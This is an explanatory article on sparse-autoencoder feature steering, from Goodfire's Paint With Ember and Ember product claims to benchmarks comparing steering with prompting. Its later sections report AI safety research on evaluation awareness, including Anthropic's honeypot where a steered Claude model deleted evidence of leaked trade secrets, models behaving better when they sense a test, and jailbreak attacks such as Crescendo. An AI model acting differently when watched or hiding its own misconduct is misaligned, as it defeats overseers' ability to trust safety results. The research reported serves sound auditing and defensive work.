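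So editing the layer that gives the most power over a picture's composition also tends to change the rest of the picture. This makes sense, because moving or adding a large object changes the background and lighting around it. But it could frustrate someone who wants to change only one corner. Goodfire's SAE is different and might do somewhat better, but it works on the same block of the same model.

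### Earlier and rival tools

People could edit pictures through a network's internals before SAEs became popular. In 2019, David Bau and colleagues identified individual neurons for objects in a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image model, and switched those neurons on and off to change its pictures. According to Surkov and colleagues, whose team includes Bau, the main difference is that an SAE doesn't need images with each object already outlined and named, as the earlier method did.

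*Case study: interpreting, manipulating and controlling CLIP* came with a live demo of image generation controlled through SAE features. Many image generators use CLIP, a model that links images with text. Changing CLIP's features alters the description the generator works from, so it gives less control over where things appear in the image than editing individual patches does.

The closest rival is SAEPaint, which Surkov and colleagues built for the same model. Its users generate a picture from an ordinary prompt and then brush a single feature onto part of it. The app just adds that feature to every patch under the brush, which is simpler than what Goodfire's does. SAEPaint covers four blocks, including the ones for detail and for colour, so users can change an object's texture as well as what is in the scene. Goodfire mainly added the factors, dragging and a canvas that needed no prompt.

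Concept sliders, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, are small add-ons to a model's weights, each trained for one attribute, such as a person's age. They adjust the whole picture, and someone has to decide in advance which sliders to train. Spatial conditioning lets users control position instead. ControlNet, also from 2023, is an extra network that makes an image model follow a sketch, a pose or a map showing which kind of object belongs in each region. Filling in such a map closely resembles painting with concepts, and it requires no knowledge of the model's features.

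Goodfire published no comparison with any of these tools in its launch post. Its evidence from users was a footnote, where it reported that people in user testing enjoyed the experience more when the prompt was limited to style. It did not say how many people took part or what they tried to do.

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark with 296 examples in nine categories and no human users. It takes two nearly identical prompts, such as one for a cute bunny and one for a cute pig, and generates both pictures from the same noise. It then moves features from the pig picture into the bunny picture and measures how well the result matches the pig prompt and how much it differs from the original. For the same amount of change to the picture, SAE features worked better than neurons or directly copied activations in every category except deleting objects. Attempts to delete an object sometimes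 just moved it to another part of the picture.

This is good evidence for SAE features over other ways of editing activations, though the researchers also found the direct copying method highly effective. It doesn't show whether painting works better than a prompt, a slider or a sketch. It also gives little support to Paint With Ember, because the benchmark rarely selected features from the down.2.1 block. That surprised the researchers, who had seen strong effects from the block in their own app. One likely reason is that both pictures start from the same noise and almost the same prompt, so their composition is already similar.

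### What became of the tool

Paint With Ember was open to the public, and Goodfire mentioned no charge in its launch post. Strad, a recent graduate, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about using it to make a scene from an ocean wave, tall grass, a pyramid and skyscrapers. Strad described interfaces like this as one of Ember's two main commercial uses. Bissell was more modest on Latent Space in early 2026, calling his work on image models "sort of like a research demo".

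The tool was still online at the time of that interview, but the conference's write-up of Bissell's talk now describes it as retired, without giving a date or reason. Goodfire still lists the SAE on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so a programmer could build something similar. People who only want to try painting with features can use the free demo of *One-Step is Enough*.

### Goodfire's case for building it

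Goodfire presented the tool as part of its mission to help people understand AI systems and design them intentionally. It argued that interpretability lets people interact with models in ways that are impossible when they treat them as black boxes. It also thought the same methods would work on other kinds of networks, and imagined scientists finding the key features of a genome or "painting" a new molecule. It said that finding concepts without human labels would be essential for understanding superintelligent systems.

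Pictures are easy to check, which is the best part of this case. Goodfire's Myra Deng said on Latent Space that a person can see an image feature's effect immediately, while a language model's features need further work before anyone knows what they mean. She remembered Bissell's image demo as probably the first time the team felt its work could change the world.

This advantage doesn't carry over to genomes and molecules. Nobody can look at a painted molecule and tell whether it would work as a drug, the way they can look at a painted cat and see that its head is wrong. The claim about new ways of interacting is also too strong if it means putting objects where the user wants them, since ControlNet can do that without features. The tool did add a large palette that nobody had to choose in advance, and a way to take a concept apart and adjust the pieces.

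We can also learn about the model by painting. If painting a feature onto a picture reliably adds the same thing, then that feature can cause the change. The distress feature is a particularly good example because its effect adapted to each animal's body instead of just adding human hands. The model therefore seems to represent the action separately from whoever performs it.

Strad suggested that the model might understand a tiger as a lion without its mane, but the conference write-up warns that this is only an interpretation of the demo. Bissell had adjusted other features too, and many different internal arrangements could produce a tiger-like picture. The factors are also partly a product of the tool. If Goodfire asks for five factors instead of three, the same picture divides differently, so a factor called "galloping horse" is not necessarily a unit that SDXL-Turbo uses.

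The corner features show why painting isn't enough to establish what a feature means. Where they were active in ordinary pictures revealed what they represented. As with language features, a good label has to fit both when a feature is active and what it does.

Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o caption each of their down.2.1 features from the pictures that activated it. They then turned the feature on with an empty prompt and used CLIP to score how well the new picture matched the caption. The average score was 0.19, compared with 0.12 for random pictures and 0.25 for pictures generated directly from the captions, so the captions predicted the features' effects fairly well.

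The captions did worse at predicting when a feature would be active. The researchers took the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption and generated pictures from them. On average, the feature was active somewhere in only 60 percent of these pictures, compared with 6 percent for the random baseline. Poor captions, or the model leaving out part of a prompt, may explain some of the misses. Even so, a feature that paints convincing sneakers could be inactive in many of the model's pictures of sneakers, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on it to detect something dangerous.

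## Does feature steering give the control that was advertised?

Feature steering mostly does not give the control that was advertised. It does change how a model behaves, and users can vary how strongly. But in independent tests it has usually controlled models less well than a good prompt, and strong steering has damaged unrelated abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent broad comparison, tested 23 methods on two models and found no steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects.

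Goodfire made some of the boldest claims for steering in 2024. The table sets four of them beside the evidence.

| Claim | Independent evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering does what prompting alone cannot | On a scale from 0 to 2, Wu and colleagues scored prompting at 0.894 and SAE steering at 0.165 | Mostly not, though some newer methods can push a concept further than a prompt, with more side effects |
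| It replaces months of fine-tuning in minutes | Fine-tuning scored 0.615 or more in the same test, using at most 144 short examples per concept | It is quick to apply, but the result is weaker |
| Its strength can be set finely | Strength is continuous, but O'Brien and colleagues saw a model's test scores collapse between settings of 10 and 12 | Partly |
| Steering a refusal feature resists jailbreaks without affecting performance, latency or cost | O'Brien and colleagues got many more refusals, but general knowledge scores fell by 10 to 33 points with steering always on | The resistance is real. Avoiding the cost depends on steering only when needed |

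### How AxBench compared steering with prompting

Goodfire compared Conscious Llama, its main demonstration, only with the unsteered model. A fairer test would compare it with an unsteered Llama prompted to discuss consciousness at length, but Goodfire's sales post doesn't include one.

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, a month after Ember's launch, does make this kind of comparison. They steered the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model, at two layers each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the public labels for Google DeepMind's Gemma SAEs. The task was to get the model to include a given concept in its answers to ordinary requests, such as mentioning baseball when asked for a poem.

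For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the request. For SAE steering, they added the direction of the feature labeled with that concept. They tried 14 strengths on ten requests per concept, used five of the requests to pick the best strength, and reported the score on the other five. The steering strength was therefore tuned to each concept, while the prompt had no such setting.

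A language model then gave every answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, addressing the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any mark is zero, the score is zero, so a fluent answer about baseball that ignores the request scores zero.

| Method | What it does | Average score | Win rate against SAE steering |
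|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one steering direction per concept | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 58.7% |
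| SAE feature chosen by label | Adds the feature's direction | 0.165 | – |
| SAE feature chosen from examples | Adds the direction of the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 48.8% |

Four other steering methods scored between 0.026 and 0.127. Full fine-tuning took a lot of compute, so the researchers tried it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

Each mark is a whole number, so an answer scores either 0 or at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means at most about one SAE-steered answer in six scored above zero on all three marks. With prompting, at least 44 percent did.

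The gap between prompting and SAE steering was also wider on the larger model. The score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, probably because the larger model follows instructions better, while the score for SAE steering barely changed. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a bad sign for a technique meant for frontier models.

AxBench penalized SAEs when a feature's automatic label was wrong, because the steered model then failed the test even if the feature did something else well. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels often described particular tokens instead of broader ideas, and that this partly explains the low scores. For the 2B model they also had to use SAEs trained on the version without instruction tuning.

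But Ember's customers depended on automatic labels too, so a test that includes labelling errors is closer to what they would have experienced. Ember also offered contrastive search, which starts from example chats. The last row of the table shows a similar method, which chooses the feature from labelled examples, and it didn't help. AxBench didn't test the Llama models that Goodfire hosted, so Ember could have done better or worse.

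### Better features and newer methods

Several researchers replied that AxBench had used the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an output score for its influence on what the model writes, and discarded low-scoring features. This nearly tripled the steering scores from AxBench. At one layer, SAE features outperformed every other method that edits activations, and at another they reached 90.7 percent of the best method's score.

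That is a big improvement, and it shows that AxBench underestimated what SAEs can do, but they still perform much worse than prompting. Tripling the AxBench scores for the 9B model would give about 0.57 and 0.42 at the two layers, compared with about 1.07 for prompting at both.

*Steering LLMs?* replaced the features' automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that tended to activate on posts tagged "baseball" got the label "baseball". The researchers kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the steered 9B model scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline.

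This was not a like-for-like comparison, because the LoRA figure came from the original AxBench labels, many of which are harder than tags such as "baseball". Prompting also scored better with the simpler tags. It remained ahead, though the researchers noted that it is a hard baseline to match because models are trained specifically to follow prompts.

Other work improved the steering method itself. Wu, Yu and colleagues, a team that included several of AxBench's creators, proposed a method called RePS in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). RePS trains the intervention on preferences between answers that do and don't contain the concept. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, it substantially narrowed the gap with prompting.

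*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) presents a method that searches for a good combination of sparse features instead of amplifying a single one. The paper tests it by steering answers to the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify thinking skills from remembering to creating. The method beat ordinary steering vectors on five levels, sometimes by a tiny margin (1.399 against 1.389 for "evaluate"). Every method scored below 0.51 on "remember".

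One method has outscored prompting on AxBench, at the one layer tested in each of the two Gemma models. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an intervention to imitate the changes a prompt makes to a model's activations. The intervention scored higher because it got more of the target concept into the answers, but on the 2B model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request.

The strongest steering methods have therefore moved away from the product Goodfire sold. RePS and the prompt-imitating method need training for the behaviour the user wants, whereas SAEs were attractive because they offered a ready-made catalogue of features that needed no such training.

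Yang and colleagues then tested for a much wider range of side effects in the prompt-imitating method, RePS and 21 others, including the two SAE methods from AxBench. They measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, as well as fluency and relevance. On the 9B model, the prompt-imitating method raised the concept mark by 1.30 points out of 2, but worsened the side-effect measures by a normalized average of 0.12.

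Both results can be right, because AxBench measures only two kinds of side effects, and a method can score best on it and still do harm that only a broader test would detect. Yang and colleagues also tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The steered concept often still appeared, but relevance and fluency tended to decline more. A business serving customers in several languages would need to test its settings in each of them.

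### Can it replace fine-tuning?

Changing a feature is quick once an SAE exists, but Goodfire's post includes no timed example or side-by-side test to show that the result can replace months of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning clearly beat feature steering in AxBench, and it didn't take months. The researchers generated 144 examples for each concept, half of them showing the concept, at less than $0.00006 each. The text for one concept therefore cost less than a cent, although training also required computation. For simple changes to style or subject matter, it is wrong to compare steering with months of fine-tuning.

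A company might well spend months fine-tuning a model on its support conversations, but much of that work teaches the model how the company handles particular problems, and steering a friendliness feature can't do that.

Finding a feature that works can also take longer than minutes. For most forums, the labelling and testing in *Steering LLMs?* took up to 24 hours on one machine with Nvidia's H100 chips. An advantage of having a catalogue is that a supplier could do this work once and share the results with all its customers.

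An SAE may not be the best way to get a quick result. In AxBench, the simple difference-in-means method scored 0.239, while the SAE scored 0.165. Wisent sells a similar method. For a customer who already knows which behaviour it wants, a few dozen examples may be more useful than a catalogue of thousands of features.

### How finely can the strength be set?

Goodfire's chart of response lengths suggested that a continuous scale worked for conciseness. But such a scale is generally useful only if the behaviour changes gradually and there is a wide enough range of settings between one that does nothing and one that breaks the model.

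Steering strongly enough to change a model's answers can also reduce its general ability. When O'Brien and colleagues turned up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, the model's answers mostly began to change at clamp values above 10. At 10, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had already fallen from 68.8 to 58.6 percent. At 12, it was 36.0 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

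Wu and colleagues found that steering more strongly made answers less relevant with every method they tried. At the earlier layers, steering beyond a certain strength also made the concept less evident. With a slider for a feature like this, the concept would be most evident somewhere in the middle, and the user would have to find that setting separately for each feature.

A slider also gives fine control over the strength of a trait, but not over its exact form. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting on broad targets but fell far behind on more specific ones, while prompting worked about equally well at all three levels. A company's brand voice is usually a specific target, such as warmth without slang or confidence without promises about delivery dates, and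 a developer can write those conditions into a prompt.

### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic had already measured some of these problems in *Evaluating feature steering*, published on 25 October 2024, less than four weeks before Goodfire's sales post. The study tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, at steering strengths from −20 to 20.

Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on scores on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge. Outside this "sweet spot", scores fell sharply, sometimes so far that the model became unusable. The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's most famous demonstration of steering, ran at ten times its feature's maximum. If the two studies used the same scale, that was well outside the range.

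Some features worked as hoped. Raising the strength of one labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced the model's overall bias score on BBQ, a test of social bias, by about 3 percent and its age bias score by 17 percent, without lowering accuracy. Raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 percent more often.

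Other features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Over the same range, "Gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10 percent and age bias even more, by 13 percent. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while the immigration feature increased them by only 3.9 percent.

All of this happened inside the sweet spot, where steering preserved the model's general knowledge but still changed its opinions on other subjects. A business that only checked whether its steered chatbot could still answer factual questions would have missed the change.

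Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, but it also reported that prompts had comparable off-target effects in a small follow-up test. The study covered only 29 features out of millions and used multiple-choice questions, with ten noisy samples for each. The researchers steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, which may have added side effects.

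Later work on bias mostly used directions computed for that purpose instead of SAE features. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trained a steering vector on 300 examples for each of eight kinds of social bias, chose the layer and strength on separate data, and reported less bias. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) reduced gender bias by adjusting how far the activations point along a gender direction. These results show that steering can reduce bias, but not that a customer could do it by picking a feature from a catalogue.

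### Refusal features and jailbreaks

The most ambitious of the four claims was the promise in Goodfire's Ember launch announcement of jailbreak resistance without any loss of performance.

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, had published a test of refusal steering a month earlier. They clamped one feature in Phi-3 Mini and compared the steered model with the ordinary model and with a version whose system prompt told it to consider safety before answering. WildGuard is a set of safe and harmful requests, many of them written as jailbreaks. Crescendo is an attack that works towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation.

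| Percentage | Ordinary model | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks, average | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

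At a strength of 10, the feature made the model safer, raising its refusal rate for harmful requests by 32 points, compared with 11 for the system prompt. But the system prompt worked better against Crescendo and barely changed the model's performance in knowledge and mathematics.

The researchers had expected the steered model to refuse more safe requests, but its lower test scores surprised them. They found no refusals in its answers to the knowledge and mathematics tests. It gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it strongly favoured option C.

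To test whether the problem was specific to refusal, the researchers instead turned up a feature for Western philosophy. This could lower test scores even more than steering refusal did. In one answer, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage seems to come from steering these features in general, not only from a conflict between safety and ability.

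They also tried Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that Ember hosted, with an SAE they had trained themselves. Refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose from 59.8 to 80.0 percent, while the MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 59.1.

These results don't directly refute Goodfire, because O'Brien and colleagues steered the model on every request in their tests, while Goodfire proposed steering only after detecting a jailbreak. When the detector doesn't flag a request, the model's activations are unchanged. If the detector wrongly flagged 2 percent of ordinary questions, and steering lowered accuracy on those by 10 points, average accuracy on ordinary questions would fall by only 0.2 points.

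The detector then determines how much protection the system gives. Suppose it catches 80 percent of harmful requests, and the ones it misses are no harder for the model to refuse than the others. With O'Brien and colleagues' figures for a strength of 10, the model would refuse about 84 percent of harmful requests (0.8 × 90.7 + 0.2 × 58.3). The real figure could be lower, because attackers would try to write prompts that the detector misses.

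A developer with a good detector could also block the request instead of steering the model. Steering is more useful for borderline requests, where O'Brien and colleagues suggested trying it. A model steered to be more cautious can still help a novelist with a poisoning scene, whereas a filter can only allow or block the request.

Goodfire tested its jailbreak-resistant model on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak prompts. The announcement's text gives no success rates before and after steering, no rate of wrongly refused requests, and no measurements of general performance, speed or cost, though it points readers to a notebook for more detail. The claim about speed and cost is plausible because adding a direction to an activation takes very little computation, but the claim about performance needed evidence, especially after O'Brien and colleagues' results.

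### Why a label may not predict the effect

A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it, but the effect of steering depends on how the rest of the model uses the feature's direction. For example, a model could have a feature that detects sarcasm in a customer's message and use it to work out what the customer wants. Turning that feature up might make the model treat sincere messages as sarcastic without making its own replies sarcastic.

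Arad and colleagues found that this division is common. Most features in their two Gemma models had either a high input score, meaning they mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, or a high output score. Few had both. Someone who searches the labels for "sarcasm" will often find a feature that detects sarcasm but doesn't produce it.

The AxBench results also support this. When Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples instead of the features' labels, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly.

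Studies disagree about how often features that detect a concept also produce it. *Steering LLMs?* matched features to tags only by when the features activated, and most of the chosen features still produced their concepts when turned up. Adding the output score brought only a modest improvement. But the tags were mostly common topics, and a feature that detects a topic like baseball may be more likely to produce it than one that detects a style or an attitude. If so, steering would work less well for customization, which mostly concerns style and attitude.

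An SAE can also split one concept across several features. A larger dictionary might have separate features for polite greetings, polite refusals and polite requests, and none for politeness as a whole. Turning up the feature with the best statistical match would then change only part of the behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that there are better ways to steer than picking the top-scoring features. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour were often about as effective as the top-scoring ones, so including them could improve the result.

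Off-target effects have a related cause. Later layers contain features of their own, and each is sensitive to some directions more than others. If d is the direction of the steered feature, a is the steering strength, and g_j is the direction to which later feature j is most sensitive, then for small pushes:

change in feature j ≈ a × (g_j · d)

Suppose g_j · d, the change in later feature j per unit of steering strength, is 0.6 for the feature the user wants to change, and 0.04 and 0.03 for two unrelated ones. If a change has to reach 0.05 to matter, neither unrelated change matters at a strength of 1. At a strength of 2, they grow to 0.08 and 0.06, and both matter. Stronger steering therefore enlarges existing side effects and adds new ones, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that effects and side effects generally grow together.

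In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to identify clean features before steering them. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature pushed the output in a consistent direction across different texts, and how many later features it disturbed. Properties that can be measured before steering, such as how crowded a feature's direction is by its neighbours, predicted both fairly well.

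The best predictor differed from model to model. On new texts, choosing the features with the best predictions improved consistency and reduced disturbance in GPT-2, but it improved only consistency in the small Pythia model and reduced only disturbance in Llama 3.1 8B. The benefit in Gemma was partial. A supplier could use this method to remove some of the worst features from its catalogue, but would have to redo the work for each model. Duan measured the effect on the next token after short Wikipedia passages, so a feature that performed well in this test could still cause problems in a long conversation.

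### Where steering keeps an advantage

Adjustable strength is an advantage, even if the useful range is narrow. Yang and colleagues found that it lets users get stronger effects than prompting does, if they accept the side effects. That could suit a novelty chatbot or a game character, where an obsession with bridges is part of the appeal, but it would rarely suit customer service.

Steering can also be harder for users to override. A system prompt is text, so a user can write more text that contradicts it, but nothing the user types removes a steering edit. Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS to suppress concepts, and the suppression withstood prompt attacks that defeated prompt-based suppression. This is good evidence for trained steering, but RePS doesn't use SAE features.

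The evidence for SAE features is mixed. An attacker can't remove the steering, but can still find a conversation in which it isn't enough. O'Brien and colleagues identified their refusal feature from a refused request for a Molotov cocktail manual. Crescendo attacks on that subject succeeded 96.6 percent of the time against the system prompt and 45.5 percent against the feature set to 12. For malware, the attacks succeeded 7.8 percent of the time against the system prompt and 40.4 percent against the feature.

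Goodfire said that steering should supplement prompting, not replace it, and this part of its case has held up better than the rest. In tests of instruction following, *Steer Like the LLM* found that adding activation steering to a prompt consistently improved accuracy over the prompt alone, although some models became less coherent.

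## Is customizing a model the same work as making it safe?

Customizing a model is only partly the same work as making it safe. The two jobs share many tools, but customization needs an effect that people notice in ordinary conversations, while safety needs good behaviour on rare inputs and on inputs from people who want the model to misbehave. Safety also needs some assurance that testers haven't missed a problem. The overlap is greatest in detection, where a business and a safety team may want the same classifier. Safety auditors also use steering, and audits can tolerate side effects that would ruin a product.

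### The argument that it is

Goodfire titled Ember's launch paper "Scaling Interpretability for Frontier Model Alignment", though it had also been promoting feature steering as a way to set brand voice. The reasoning is that a supplier trains one SAE, labels its features, and writes one piece of code to edit activations, all of which works the same way whether the label is "concise" or "deceptive". If a retailer pays for the first feature, safety researchers get the second at little extra cost.

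Customers also expose faults that researchers might not look for. Rakuten's filter for personal data had to handle Japanese text, and Bissell said on Latent Space that the way the model splits Japanese into tokens caused many bugs. Deng says that Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, spends a lot of time with customers, tries current methods on their problems, and uses the failures to decide what to research next.

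The weakest part of the argument is the claim that customization sales pay for safety tools. Ember probably earned little from its public price list, and most of Goodfire's known funding came from investors. So far, investors expecting future customers seem to have paid for more of the safety tools than customers have.

Goodfire's research has helped with safety at a frontier lab, though. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in September 2025, describes using a Goodfire method called model diff amplification. It exaggerates the differences between a new model and an older one so that rare behaviours show up more often. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The method combines the scores from both models:

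amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

If a token scores 1 in the old model and 3 in the new one, it scores 5 at α = 1. The formula gives the new model at α = 0 and the old one at α = −1. When Anthropic amplified the differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, remarks that a scenario looked like a test appeared more often in the output, and often earlier.

This is real safety work that uses a supplier's method, but it doesn't use features or an SAE. It supports the idea that an interpretability company can contribute to safety. It is much weaker evidence that tools for customizing chatbots are also safety tools.

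### The argument that it isn't

Suppose a shop turns up a friendliness feature and reads 100 of the chatbot's answers. If nearly all of them sound friendly, the shop has most of what it needs. Now suppose a safety team runs 100 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

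p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 100 tests, the team can rule out failure rates above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. A model that has a million conversations a day could still fail in tens of thousands of them. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. These estimates hold only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers choose inputs because they are unusual.

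Missing features also matter more for safety than for customization. A customer who searches a catalogue for dry humour and finds nothing knows that the feature is missing. But if a safety team finds no sign of deception, it can't tell whether the model isn't deceptive or the SAE never learned the relevant feature.

Goodfire's Bissell said on Latent Space that for removing a known behaviour, such as making up facts, it is often better to train a probe for that behaviour than to hope the SAE has isolated it. He also worried that turning down a hallucination feature might make the model worse at creative writing. Even a feature that worked perfectly would need different settings for different customers, since a novelist might accept some made-up facts that a hospital wouldn't.

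These tools may still be useful for safety, but a supplier can satisfy its customization customers without doing the extra testing that safety requires. Whether it does that testing depends on who pays for it and why.

### Steering a model that knows it is being tested

Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 is one of the best examples of using steering for safety work. Models can often recognize when they are in a safety test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It is called verbalized evaluation awareness when the model mentions this in its written reasoning or its answer. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its score may overstate how well it will behave in real use.

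To check this, Anthropic chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might support evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a real scenario and one describing a fictional one. They pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every token, and observed how the model behaved.

The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model could get away with something unethical. In one, a company's AI assistant had been sharing trade secrets and had a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unsteered model emphatically refused. When the researchers suppressed the direction representing being tested, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

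| Test | Unsteered Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Strong steering can damage a model, so a few bad actions might only mean that the researchers had broken it. To check, they also steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength. On the honeypots, this reduced mentions of testing less than the original steering did and produced no misaligned actions. This control makes the experiment convincing, and anyone selling steering as a product would benefit from a similar one.

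Some doubts remain, partly because the researchers tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly degrading the answers, and left out nonsensical answers. In the file-deletion example, the steered model didn't reason about the deletion, so the steering may have made it less thoughtful instead of making it believe the situation was real. The directions may also have mixed evaluation awareness with something closer to ethics, though Anthropic thought this less likely because the contrasting prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour.

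The Transformer article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out that the results don't mean the model is secretly misaligned. That seems right, since even the steered model behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models. But the model scored zero misaligned actions partly because it recognized the test, and nobody could have told from the score alone how much that recognition mattered.

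Someone choosing features by their labels alone could easily have passed over most of the ten. They had names such as "Fake or suspicious content", "Fantasy / fiction" and "Living in a simulation or dream", and none was called "being tested". Anthropic noticed four of them because they had become more active on misalignment tests during training.

### Later audits

Anthropic has kept using the method, with smaller effects in at least two later models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be easier to misuse in real conditions than in tests, or its suspicion might be part of how it recognizes misuse anywhere, in which case that suspicion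 would protect real users too. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

The results for Claude Mythos Preview were similar, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary. Suppression again increased cooperation with human misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still behaved better than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

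The problem hasn't gone away. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 said it was being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found that Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still has a section on analysing the model's internals, as part of its discussion of how far to trust the rest of the assessment.

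### Does suppression show how a model really behaves?

An auditor can't know for certain how a model will behave in deployment, so Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, built a model whose behavior they knew. They trained it to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to its Python code more often when it was being evaluated. Steering then made it write code during evaluation as it would in deployment. They had computed the steering direction from the model before this training, so the method didn't depend on having seen the habit. The test is clean, though a habit of adding type hints may be easier to uncover than a tendency to deceive.

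Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes to tell test prompts from real conversations in six open models. In every model, the probe on the best layer separated the two fairly well, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's reading for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test (correlation below 0.19). An auditor who suppresses these mentions therefore can't assume that doing so also removes the awareness.

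Evaluation awareness also comes in different kinds. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a model complied with risky requests more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. The gap was 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the steering. Turning down evaluation awareness as if it were one quantity could therefore raise or lower a safety score, depending on which kind it mostly affected.

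Steering gives auditors useful evidence that a test score may be inflated, but it doesn't give them a corrected score. Providing this evidence is much easier than customizing a product. Auditors only need the steered model for the length of an experiment and can compare it with controls, while a customer has to deal with the side effects for as long as they use the model.

### Goodfire's study of evaluation awareness

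Goodfire worked on the same problem with the UK AI Security Institute and published the study, "Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety" by Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom, on 4 May 2026. According to the LessWrong post *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, the researchers ran models on about 19 safety benchmarks, including sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. A second language model then read the written reasoning and flagged any answer in which the tested model had explicitly considered that it might be in a test.

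They found nearly twice as much verbalized awareness of being tested in OLMo 3.1 as in OLMo 3. According to their documentation, these open models share the same base and training data, but OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The extra training is therefore the likely cause, which is worrying because nobody was training the model to spot tests.

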